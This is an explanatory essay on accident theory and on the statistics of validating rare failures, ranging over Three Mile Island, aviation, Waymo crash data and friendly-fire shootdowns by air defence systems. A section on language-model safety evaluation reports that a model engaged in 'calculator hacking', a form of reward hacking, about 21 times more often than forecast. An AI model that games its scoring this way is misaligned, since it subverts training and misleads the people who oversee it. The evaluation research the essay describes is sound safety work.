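Perrow concluded that "the system caused the accident, not the operators", as quoted in *High reliability organizations* (2019). The sequence of events supports him well: no single fault was remarkable, more than 100 alarms sounded in the first few minutes, and the leak had made the pressurizer reading, normally a good guide, misleading. The operators' actions also illustrate his fourth step, because they had been trained not to let the pressurizer fill, and following that training made the accident worse.

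The case fits tight coupling less well. The core stayed under water for well over an hour after the valve stuck, and closing the second valve in that time would probably have saved it. The operators had time to act but did not know what was wrong. A sensor on the stuck valve could have shown them the problem, so the accident was partly due to an ordinary design mistake.

### Two claims that are easy to confuse

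Perrow argues both that some accident is bound to happen in a certain kind of system and that nobody could have foreseen the particular accident that did happen, but either claim can be true without the other.

The first claim can follow from arithmetic alone. Suppose a failure has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring each time a system operates, and the system operates three million times. The chance that it occurs at least once is:

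1 − (1 − 0.000001)³⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

A failure can be 95% likely to occur even if engineers understand it perfectly. Railway engineers can know exactly how a relay's contacts weld together and still expect it to happen somewhere on the network. Conversely, a failure nobody could have imagined might never occur.

Evidence for the second claim has to come from what people knew beforehand, and at Three Mile Island they knew a good deal. On 24 September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant whose reactor was also made by Babcock & Wilcox. *TMI operators did what they were trained to do* (Derivan, 2014), written by the shift supervisor that day, describes an event that began almost exactly like the later one. His crew, like the one at Three Mile Island, cut back the emergency cooling. They found the open valve after about 20 minutes, and the reactor was running at only 9%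 of full power, so the core survived. A Babcock & Wilcox engineer then warned in a memo that the same response could cause a very serious accident in other circumstances, and urged the company to send operators clear instructions. He wrote the memo 13 months before the Three Mile Island accident, but no new instructions followed.

Whether the accident was foreseeable therefore depends on how much detail the description includes. Nobody predicted the exact combination of closed valves, a maintenance tag, a stuck relief valve and a misleading light. Downer suggests that this combination might never recur even if the same plant ran for ten thousand years. But the presidential commission judged that the closed valves on the backup supply had no significant effect on the outcome, though they added to the confusion. If they are left out, the accident consists of a stuck relief valve, a high pressurizer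 reading and operators who cut the cooling, all of which had happened 18 months earlier.

An instruction to keep the emergency cooling running would have protected the core against many different leaks, just as extra bits correct memory errors whatever their cause. Perrow's argument is strongest where no such general protection exists, or where the protection itself creates new hazards.

### Organisations with few accidents

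Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, instead looked for organisations that did dangerous work with very few disasters and asked how they managed it. Their main examples were American aircraft carriers, air traffic control and the operation of an electricity grid. The resulting work is known as *high reliability theory*.

Their findings challenge Perrow's fourth step. *Organizing for Reliability* describes organisations with "different authority structures for normal, high tempo, and emergency times". A carrier has a strict chain of command, but the lowest-ranking sailor on deck can abort a landing. At least three people share control over setting the gear that stops each aircraft. Crews also rehearse and study failures in advance, because a disaster would do too much harm to be an acceptable way to learn. An organisation that can switch between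 central and local control as conditions change does not have to choose one permanently.

This is a good answer, but its examples may not be the kind of system that worried Perrow. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009), in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers made it loosely coupled. The designers divided the sky into sectors, with limited and controlled handovers between them. Controllers also keep aircraft far enough apart to correct a mistake before it causes harm. Perrow himself thought that better organisation and technology had made air traffic control less complex and less tightly coupled. If so, its safety record supports his advice to loosen the coupling.

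The sailor's authority is also narrow. He can only abort a landing, which sends the aircraft back into mostly empty sky, so he needs to know little about the rest of the operation. At a busy airport, aborting a landing can be dangerous. Leveson and colleagues mention pilots who did so and came too close to an aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. Local authority works best when there is a safe state that anyone can choose without checking what everyone else is doing.

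The Berkeley researchers chose organisations with good records, so their sample would have excluded any organisation with the same practices and a bad record. This makes it hard to tell which practices caused the success. Their definition of a good record was also loose. Roberts asked how many times an organisation could have failed catastrophically and did not, and counted it as highly reliable if the answer was in the tens of thousands. Dulac and colleagues object that a hazardous activity could fail at any second, and a day has 86,400 seconds, so an organisation could pass this test and still have a catastrophe every day. They prefer accident rates for a given activity over a set time, and by that measure landing on an aircraft carrier is fairly dangerous.

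### Can anyone test the theory?

Hopkins argued in *The limits of normal accident theory* (1999) that Perrow's theory covers only a very small category of accidents, that its concepts are too poorly defined to determine which accidents belong in that category, and that it offers little help with policy.

Perrow's supporters can accept the first objection. He did not count Chernobyl, *Challenger* or the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India as normal accidents, and Downer argues that a small category of unavoidable accidents is still worth knowing about. The second objection is harder to answer because there is no agreed scale for complexity or coupling, and Perrow admitted in a footnote that he might have judged some systems partly by how often they had accidents. If so, using his ratings to explain the accidents would be circular. He thought researchers would have to test the scheme on other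 systems, with more rigorous concepts.

Leveson and colleagues compared Perrow's chart with the accident record and found a poor match. Perrow rated nuclear weapons and aircraft as both complex and tightly coupled, yet no nuclear weapon has ever detonated by accident and airliners rarely crash. Mining is relatively low on the chart but has always been dangerous. Part of the mismatch arises because the industries involve different hazards. A bakery can be as complicated as a chemical plant, but an accident there can't poison a town. Leveson and colleagues also argue that Perrow was wrong to rate whole industries, because engineers can build two reactors with very different amounts of coupling.

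Perrow claimed only that accidents were inevitable, so a low accident rate does not strictly refute him. This makes his claim very hard to test, because one accident would confirm it and any number of years without one would be compatible with it. A more useful version would predict that, among systems with similar hazards, the more complex and tightly coupled ones have more accidents. Leveson and colleagues regard that much as obviously correct.

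They reject Perrow's claim that such accidents are inevitable. In their view, he considered only one way to make systems safer, which was to add backups and protective devices. They agree that these add complexity, but designers can also remove a hazard, separate parts that need not affect each other, or simplify the design. Leveson treats safety as a matter of *constraints*, limits on behaviour that the whole system has to enforce, such as a minimum distance between aircraft. A constraint can rule out a whole class of accidents without a list of their causes. STPA, the hazard analysis method described earlier, is her way of finding where a system might fail to enforce a constraint.

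Enforcing a constraint can still require foresight. NASA's Mars Polar Lander had to keep its engines running until it reached the ground. Investigators attributed its loss in 1999 to a brief false signal that the landing legs produced as they unfolded during the descent. The software treated the signal as a touchdown and shut off the engines. The legs and the software both worked as specified. The constraint was correct, but enforcing it depended on knowing when the spacecraft had landed, and the designers had not allowed for the false signal from the legs.

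Dulac and colleagues also think that many accidents follow a recognisable pattern. Under pressure to save money or meet deadlines, an organisation gradually weakens its safeguards until a small disturbance can cause a disaster. If that disturbance had not occurred, another would have. They give the example of Walkerton in Ontario, where about 2,400 people fell ill and seven died after bacteria contaminated the town's water. The province had earlier closed a government testing laboratory, and the private laboratories that took over did not have to report contamination to the ministries responsible. An analyst could have noticed that the ministries no longer received the warnings they depended on, even though nobody could have predicted the day the water would become dangerous.

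### Nuclear weapons as a test

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan tried to settle the dispute by working out what each school would predict about the American nuclear arsenal, then searching military archives for accidents and near misses. He considered the arsenal a hard test for Perrow's theory because there had been no accidental nuclear war, and the military had the money, discipline and strong motive for safety that high reliability theorists considered important.

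Sagan found many more close calls than the public record had suggested. One night during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm linked to other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, somebody had wired the alarm wrongly, so it sounded the order for nuclear-armed interceptors to take off. The pilots believed war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway flashing his lights to stop them.

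In another case, the backup created the danger. The Air Force kept a bomber circling near the early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland so that, if the radar went silent, the crew could report whether the cause was an attack or a breakdown. The bomber carried hydrogen bombs. In January 1968, one of these aircraft caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base. There was no nuclear explosion, but one could have destroyed the radar and looked exactly like an attack.

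Sagan concluded that the evidence fitted Perrow's theory better. Leveson and colleagues think his cases can support either side, because they could show how lucky the United States was or how many layers of protection it had. Choosing between these readings requires knowing how likely each incident was to get past the remaining safeguards, which a history of near misses cannot show. The cases are better evidence about foresight, because the people who designed the alarms and the bomber patrols evidently had not planned for these combinations.

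### When the engineering theory is wrong

Perrow's accidents involve parts that engineers understand. Downer describes another kind, the *epistemic accident*, which happens because engineers relied on a reasonable, well-supported belief that turned out to be false. The memory chips that lost data to radioactive packaging are a harmless example.

His main case involves a fail-safe design. On 28 April 1988, a Boeing 737 flying as Aloha Airlines flight 243 between two Hawaiian islands lost an 18-foot length of its cabin roof at 24,000 feet. A flight attendant was swept out to her death, but the pilots managed to land. Boeing had anticipated that the aircraft's skin might tear, so it had divided the skin into panels about 10 inches square, with reinforcing straps between them. A crack was meant to turn when it reached a strap and open a small flap, letting air escape while the rest of the cabin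 held. The design allowed for cracks of up to 40 inches.

Boeing had tested this design in two ways. Engineers drove two 15-inch blades through a pressurised section, because they expected the largest tears to come from a broken engine blade, and the skin opened safely in a flap. They also pressurised and depressurised half a fuselage 150,000 times, twice as many times as they expected in an aircraft's working life, and found no major cracks.

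But the test fuselage was new, dry and properly glued, while the Aloha aircraft was 19 years old and flew in warm, salty air. Faults in the glue had let water in between its metal sheets, and corrosion forced the sheets apart. This put extra stress on the rivets, and tiny cracks formed around neighbouring rivet holes. A row of these cracks suddenly joined into one that was too long for the straps to stop. Engineers had believed that such cracks grew slowly enough for routine inspections to find them.

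Downer compares the two kinds of accident roughly as follows.

| | Normal accident | Epistemic accident |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Familiar small faults combine | A well-supported belief is false |
| More likely in | Complex, tightly coupled systems | Highly innovative systems |
| Could the same accident happen again? | Very unlikely | Likely, until engineers correct the belief |
| What engineers learn | Little | A great deal |

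A plain sheet of a new material can therefore be risky without being complex. Two de Havilland Comet airliners broke up within four months in 1954 because of metal fatigue. The first fell into the sea, and investigators could not work out why before the second crashed.

Downer's claim that the Aloha accident was neither foreseeable nor preventable is doubtful. The National Transportation Safety Board investigated the accident and blamed the airline's maintenance programme for missing the damage. Boeing had known for years that the glue on its early 737s was unreliable. It had proposed inspecting all the joints of this type, but the Federal Aviation Administration had made only some of the inspections compulsory. A passenger remembered seeing a crack in the fuselage as she boarded. Downer replies that accident reports conventionally assign blame, and that the maintenance of a working aircraft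 always looks untidy when investigators examine it closely. He is probably right that nobody expected the straps to fail as they did. But as at Three Mile Island, people knew enough to prevent the accident without understanding exactly how it would happen.

### The airline record

Airliners are surprisingly safe if engineers cannot find all their false beliefs in advance. The International Air Transport Association counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights in 2024, about one in every 5.8 million. The rate of all accidents, including non-fatal ones, fell from one per 456,000 flights in 2011–2015 to one per 810,000 in 2020–2024. Deaths vary much more from year to year. The Air India crash at Ahmedabad in June 2025 killed 241 people on board, almost as many as all the fatal accidents of 2024 combined.

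This is strong evidence that a technology Perrow considered complex and tightly coupled can have a very low accident rate. It is also compatible with the claim that some accident is bound to happen, since at the 2024 rate the chance of a year with no fatal accident anywhere is about one in a thousand.

Airliners' safety record is limited evidence of foresight, because much of the improvement came after accidents. In *Rational Accidents*, Downer argues that tests and models alone could not have made airliners as reliable as they are. In his earlier paper, he attributed their safety largely to a long history of instructive crashes and to manufacturers' reluctance to change a design they had learned so much about. For instance, they were slow to replace aluminium with composite materials because decades of experience with aluminium would no longer apply. In 1980, the head of the Federal Aviation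 Administration told Congress that understanding aircraft was a fifty-to-seventy-year process.

Some recent accidents had simpler causes. In January 2024, a panel that filled an unused doorway blew out of a 737 MAX over Oregon. Investigators found that the bolts meant to hold it were missing when the plane left the factory. In *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer treats the blowout as the result of a preventable mistake of a kind that had become unusual in aviation, and finds the return of such mistakes ominous.

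A year later, an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The National Transportation Safety Board found that, in just over three years, airliners and helicopters near the airport had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times. In 85 of these cases, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and 200 feet vertically. The sociologist Barry Turner argued in the 1970s that disasters usually follow warnings that organisations overlook, and this collision fits his account much better than Perrow's. It also happened under air traffic control, one of the high reliability theorists' best examples.

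Other industries cannot easily copy the way airliners became safe. Airlines make about 40 million flights a year in aircraft of a few similar types, so flights tend to reveal hidden weaknesses, and a crash kills at most a few hundred people. The world has a little over 400 nuclear power reactors, of many designs, and a single accident can force the evacuation of whole towns.

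## What testing can show about rare failures

Airlines fly often enough to measure how rarely their aircraft crash, but the designers of a new system have to judge its failure rate before anyone depends on it. Much of their evidence comes from tests, and even the best possible result, a long series of tests without a failure, is weak evidence about rare failures.

If a system fails with probability p on each independent trial, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For small p this is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ, which falls to 5% when np is about 3. So if the failure rate were p or higher, there would be no failures in 3/p trials at most one time in twenty. Statisticians call this 95% confidence that the rate is below p.

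To rule out a failure rate of one in a thousand, engineers need about 3,000 clean trials, which is often feasible. But a common requirement for civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Showing this by testing would take three billion hours, or about 340,000 years. Testing a thousand copies at once would still take 340 years, and a single failure would increase that time by more than half.

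The requirement is less extreme than it sounds. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a calculation that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. Each aircraft also has many critical systems.

### Attempts to shorten the wait

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli of NASA examined several ways to reduce the testing time. They were mainly concerned with software such as flight control, which has to respond many times a second.

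Engineers can track how a program's failure rate falls as programmers fix bugs, then extrapolate the trend. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to under 0.1% over five fixes. If that trend continued, the program would reach one failure in a billion 10-hour flights after 23 fixes. But each remaining bug would be harder to find than the last. For the six programs Butler and Finelli considered, finding the final bug alone would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of operation.

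Running tests faster than real time helps when a system receives inputs infrequently. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time falls to about 16 months. A flight-control computer receives at least ten inputs a second and usually can't process them much faster than that.

Voting among several versions of a program doesn't avoid the problem either, because engineers would have to show that the versions rarely fail together. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. If failures were independent, two particular versions would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, a hundred-year test would probably include no joint failures. Engineers who took this as proof of independence would overestimate the system's reliability by a factor of several hundred.

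### Even odds

Littlewood and Strigini asked how likely a clean run is to continue. They assumed that the system has a constant but unknown failure rate, and that the observer starts out treating every possible rate as equally plausible. After t₀ hours without a failure, the chance of at least t more is then:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If t equals t₀, the chance is one half. A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has even odds of running for another 1,000, and about one chance in a thousand of running for another million. To have even odds of running for a billion more hours, a system must already have run for a billion without failing.

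Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it, and Littlewood and Strigini concede that their ignorant observer is unrealistic. They therefore calculated what someone would have to believe beforehand to conclude, after 1,000 hours without a failure, that the system had a 50% chance of lasting a million more. In one example, the person had to believe beforehand that it had a 46% chance of lasting a million hours. The test raised this to only 50%, so nearly all the confidence came from the earlier belief.

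### What the arithmetic takes for granted

These calculations assume that the tests match real use, that the trials are independent, that the system doesn't change, and that somebody notices every failure.

Littlewood and Strigini point out that a software fix can introduce a new fault, and that there is no limit to how much worse this could make a program. If engineers rely on testing alone, they have to start a new test record after each update, so a company that updates its software every week never builds up a long record for any version.

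When a system moves to a new environment, earlier tests no longer match its use. The software that destroyed the first Ariane 5 had worked on Ariane 4, and more Ariane 4 flights would never have produced the oversized value that shut it down. AI researchers call this kind of change distribution shift. A new environment can also make trials depend on one another, as when the San Francisco power cut affected hundreds of Waymo cars at once.

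A low failure rate in random tests doesn't limit how often an attack will succeed, because attackers choose their inputs. If one input in a billion makes a system fail, random tests will probably miss it and ordinary users will seldom encounter it, but an attacker who finds it can send it every time.

### Adding other evidence

A formal proof can cover every possible input, so it does not depend on a sample. But it applies to a mathematical description of the system and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. The level-crossing controller that kept one record for two tracks could have been proved to follow its specification, because the mistake was in the specification. Johnson and Butler add in *Design for Validation* that proof is practical only if engineers design the system with it in mind. Proof is most useful for parts whose requirements people can state exactly.

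Simulation can concentrate on rare, dangerous situations and then correct for how seldom they arise. Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van once in a million miles, and a driverless car would hit one in a thousand of these pedestrians. Ruling out a collision rate that high on the road would take three billion miles without such a collision. If engineers simulate only the moments when somebody steps out, 3,000 runs without a collision are enough. The result is only as good as the once-in-a-million estimate and the simulated pedestrian, and engineers must first think of the situation to simulate it.

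Waymo used a similar approach when it reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of the human drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But humans had caused all the crashes in the sample, so the simulations could not reveal mistakes that only a computer would make.

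In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubts, they wrote, were now whether the test equipment was trustworthy and whether it correctly recognised failures. They also argued that good development practice is evidence that a program has no faults, which differs from evidence that it has a particular low failure rate.

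*Conservative Bayesian methods* can combine the two kinds of evidence. Engineers estimate the probability that a program is perfect, then assume the worst about everything they don't know. Suppose they are 90% sure that a program is perfect, and it passes 10,000 realistic tests. In the worst case, the remaining 10% is the chance that it has a fault that causes a failure about once in 10,000 uses. Such a fault could have escaped the tests and would still cause failures often enough to matter. The chance that the next use fails is then at most about 1 in 250,000, compared with 1 in 10,000 for the ignorant observer. The program also has at least a 90% chance of never failing.

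The 90% is hard to justify. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was collecting figures on how often a supposedly proved property turned out to be false. The method is also little help with an AI component that its developers already know makes mistakes.

Designers can instead set a lower reliability requirement for the software. British nuclear guidelines in the early 1990s did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed a lower failure rate had to have separate protection. About 30,000 tests without a failure can support a claim of one failure in 10,000 demands. Aviation authorities certified software based on how its developers had worked, without using a numerical failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini objected that this left the original requirement unproven.

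### What Waymo's mileage can establish

A large fleet can provide evidence that no test programme could. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
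| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The last row represents about three Waymo crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Even with so few crashes, the 95% confidence interval for the expected number stays below nine, so chance can't explain the difference. The reduction in injury crashes has also been stable. It was already 80% after 7.1 million miles, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026).

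*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, supports the general result. It reports that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes than human drivers over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, counting only crashes of the kind people normally report to the police. The reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin the crash rate was 4% higher than for humans, though Waymo's cars had driven few miles there. IIHS could not calculate rates for other companies because they did not publish their mileage.

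Both comparisons use an average for human drivers that includes people who are drunk or tired. Waymo's cars may also have driven in easier conditions. Jacobs, in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), notes that half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study were on streets with speed limits under 25 miles per hour, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Waymo adjusts its own benchmark for the parts of each city where its cars drive, but not for the time of day.

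The mileage is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have had fewer injury crashes than average drivers on city streets. It can't establish their injury crash rate on freeways, which the figures exclude, or in snow, which is rare in these cities. Waymo says its cars have driven too few miles for it to report a separate result for deaths. *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2025) uses a human baseline of 1.42 failures per 100 million miles, which is close to the US rate of road deaths. At that rate, it would take about 210 million miles without a fatal crash, or 330 million with one, to show that the cars were no worse than humans, and at least 420 million to show that they were twice as safe.

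The figures combine many software versions, so they are weaker evidence about the newest one. Waymo added about 50 million miles between its last two updates, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (2026). At the average rate, about 33 injury crashes would be expected over that distance, so a doubling would soon be obvious. However, only about 0.5 serious crashes would be expected, so a software release that tripled that rate would add about one, which could easily be due to chance. Waymo therefore relies on other evidence, including simulation, to decide whether a release is ready.

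### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

Developers of language models face the same problem on a larger scale. They may test a model on a few thousand queries before it answers billions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at Anthropic, describes a way to learn more from each query. A model can give different answers to the same query, so the researchers scored each query by its probability of producing a particular harmful answer, rather than as a pass or a fail. They measured this probability even for queries the model normally refused.

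The highest probability of a harmful answer in a sample of queries rises as the sample grows, and Jones and colleagues found that it often rises in a regular way. Suppose the worst of 100 queries produces the harmful answer with probability 10⁻⁶, and the worst of 1,000 with probability 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it shrinks by a third again for each tenfold increase in sample size, the worst of 10,000 queries will produce the harmful answer about once in 460 attempts, and the worst of 100,000 about once in 60. Jones and colleagues transform the probabilities so that this pattern becomes a straight line, then fit a line to the ten highest.

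Jones and colleagues tested the forecasting method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk across 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. In a wider set of tests, the method underestimated the worst query's probability of causing a failure about a third of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

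The forecasts depend on the pattern continuing at larger scales. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for up to a thousand times as many queries as in the test set, but a model in public use may need a forecast for a million times as many. They also drew the test queries and the later queries from the same source, and their simulated attackers did not adapt to the model's answers. An attacker who invents a new kind of request could succeed far more often than forecast.

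*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares OpenAI's forecasts of how often a new model would misbehave with the rates observed after release. To make the forecasts, OpenAI took real conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, and had the new model write the next reply. For types of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least half, the method correctly predicted a rise or fall 84% of the time. Its estimates were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. For GPT-5.4, though, it was no more accurate overall than assuming that the rates would stay the same as the previous model's.

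Williams and colleagues' largest prediction error for GPT-5.4 involved "calculator hacking", a form of *reward hacking*, in which a model exploits flaws in how it is scored during training. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, such as how the model's tools behaved. Changes in what users asked mattered less.

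The study's threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour was about 0.003% of conversations. By the 3/p rule, ruling out a rate that high takes 100,000 clean conversations, and rarer behaviour needs proportionally more. Researchers have since tried to reduce the number of samples needed. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) periodically check a model's half-written answers and sample more from those that seem to be heading towards a failure. They use weights to correct for the extra sampling, so the result still estimates how often the model would fail by itself. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that deliberately searching for a prompt that causes a failure doesn't provide such an estimate, because finding one doesn't show how common the failure is.

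These estimates require researchers to specify the behaviour they are counting. Williams and colleagues also had an automated system search the simulated replies for misbehaviour that nobody had listed. They found that this search would have revealed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the model in which it first appeared. But they analysed about 1.3 million conversations, and a behaviour that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not have been in any of them.

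## Automated air defence and the shooting down of friendly aircraft

Air defence crews observe so many aircraft that even a very rare mistake can happen within weeks. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights in a region with about 60 Patriot batteries, which defend against aircraft and missiles. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, estimated that the batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. American batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

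The two shootdowns amount to about one per 20,000 sorties. If the batteries observed friendly aircraft two million times, the rate is also one per million observations. By the 3/p rule, engineers would need three million observations without a mistake to rule out a rate that high. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) counts 11 engagements by American batteries, so the two friendly aircraft made up 18% of the total. The other nine targets were ballistic missiles. The share was this large despite the low error rate because friendly aircraft greatly outnumbered enemy missiles.

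### From radar echo to launch

Several steps come between a radar echo and a missile launch, and each guards against a different mistake.

| Step | What happens | What it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking | The radar detects an object, predicts where it will be next and looks for it there | Firing at a stray echo |
| Classification | A computer compares the object's speed, height and path with those of known threats | Choosing the wrong response, such as treating a missile as an aircraft |
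| Identification | Equipment sends a coded radio question, and a friendly aircraft's transponder replies | Firing at a friend |
| Engagement decision | The crew compare the track with flight corridors, reports from headquarters and the rules for opening fire | Acting on a computer's mistake, or without authority |
| Launch | A missile flies to the target, and on Patriot the operator can still abort it | A mistake that somebody notices late |

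The identification step uses *identification friend or foe* (IFF) equipment. A correct reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but no reply is poor evidence that it is an enemy, because the transponder may be broken, switched off or set to the wrong code, or the battery's own equipment may be faulty. A broken wire in a railway track circuit stops traffic just as a train would, but a broken IFF transponder makes a friendly aircraft look like an enemy and may lead the battery to fire on it.

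The steps are also less independent than they appear in the table, because a wrong classification weakens the checks that follow it. An enemy missile would not reply to an IFF question, so once a computer has labelled an aircraft as a missile, the crew will expect no reply. They also have less time to check, because a missile may be about to hit them.

Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, began working on the Patriot air defence system in the late 1970s. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) describes the system's two operating modes. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it, so the operator is *in the loop*. In automatic mode, the system fires unless the operator stops it, so the operator is *on the loop*.

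Engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more crowded and objects are easier to confuse. In automatic mode, operators have few chances to influence an engagement. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use this mode. The Army changed this practice after the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used automatic mode against Iraq's Scud missiles, which left too little time for people to control each step.

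### A real missile discarded as a false echo

On 25 February 1991, a Scud missile hit an American barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 soldiers. A Patriot battery protecting the area did not fire. The General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, traced the failure to the tracking step.

Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second. To convert the count into seconds, the computer multiplied it by 0.1, but 0.1 has no exact form in binary, just as a third has no exact form in decimals. The computer kept 24 bits and dropped the rest, which made its value too small by about 0.000000095. A clock counts 3.6 million tenths of a second in 100 hours, so by then the error was:

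3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds

A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time. The battery at Dhahran had been running for over 100 hours. Its radar detected the Scud, then searched for it in the wrong place and found nothing, so the computer treated the first detection as a false echo.

Tracking depends on the difference between two times, so the clock error would have mattered much less if it had been the same throughout the program. According to the mathematician Robert Skeel, programmers had added a more accurate time conversion in some places but not in others, so the errors no longer cancelled out.

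Israeli users had already reported on 11 February that Patriot became less accurate after eight hours of continuous running. The Army released corrected software on 16 February. On 21 February it warned units about "very long" running times, but did not say how long that was. The new software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) reports that specialists had given the upgrade low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without a restart, which would have reset the clock.

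### What the crew of the *Vincennes* believed

The cruiser USS *Vincennes* had Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft and ships and helps the crew choose targets and weapons. On 3 July 1988, the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's military also used. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter and decided to fire about four minutes after it appeared on their radar. Two missiles destroyed the airliner and killed all 290 people on board.

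The official investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the ship's recorded data with what the crew had reported.

| | Recorded data | Crew's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Height | Climbing | Descending towards the ship |
| IFF reply | Civilian code | Military code associated with F-14s |

The investigators thought the IFF operator had probably left the equipment set to the airport's distance, where it picked up a military aircraft on the ground. They attributed the mistake about height largely to stress and to the crew interpreting the data to fit the attack they expected.

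Ding gives more weight to the display. It showed an aircraft's current height but not whether it was climbing or descending, so during a battle the crew had to compare readings taken at different times. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at RCA, which built Aegis, had used an earlier system in combat, and in the mid-1970s he argued for a rate-of-climb display. His managers replied that screen space was limited, that operators might have too much information, and that the radar's beam could make the calculation unreliable. Jaffe told Ding that some of these objections were valid.

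The crew may instead have confused the airliner's height with its distance from the ship, which was decreasing, or they may have looked up the wrong aircraft. According to a reconstruction by Kristen Ann Dotterway, a Navy captain, Aegis automatically changed the airliner's track number from 4474 to 4131, the number another American ship was using for the same aircraft. The computer then gave 4474 to a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier. When somebody on the *Vincennes* asked about 4474, the system would have correctly reported that the Navy aircraft was descending.

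The failure was foreseeable. Jaffe had expected crews to have trouble telling whether an aircraft was climbing. A designer could also have asked what would happen if a track number changed during an engagement, and added an alert as a simple precaution. More realistic tests might also have exposed these problems. The General Accounting Office reported, based on interviews conducted before the shootdown, that crews in Aegis trials could often deduce when and from which direction a test threat would appear.

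### Patriot and the Tornado

On 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no reply. According to the British inquiry, the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired in self-defence, killing both airmen in the Tornado.

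The inquiry found a weakness at almost every step. The classification criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq might have. The Tornado's IFF had probably failed, and the battery had not loaded the codes for another IFF mode that might have identified the Tornado. The battery's main communications equipment had not yet arrived, so the crew knew less about what other units could see. The inquiry thought the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed if the crew had waited to fire.

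But the Army had not trained crews to wait. Hawley quotes the Army's emphasis on "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question". An Army inquiry called the system "too lethal" for crews with such limited training, which it criticised for teaching "rote drills" instead of judgement.

Operational tests had already shown that Patriot could misclassify aircraft, but developers had not fully corrected the problem and the Army had not included it in operator training. Hawley had also warned the Army about relying on automatic mode in a 1992 paper. A specialist on the investigating team later told him that the paper had predicted everything that went wrong. However, it was a general warning about automation and could not have covered details such as the missing IFF codes.

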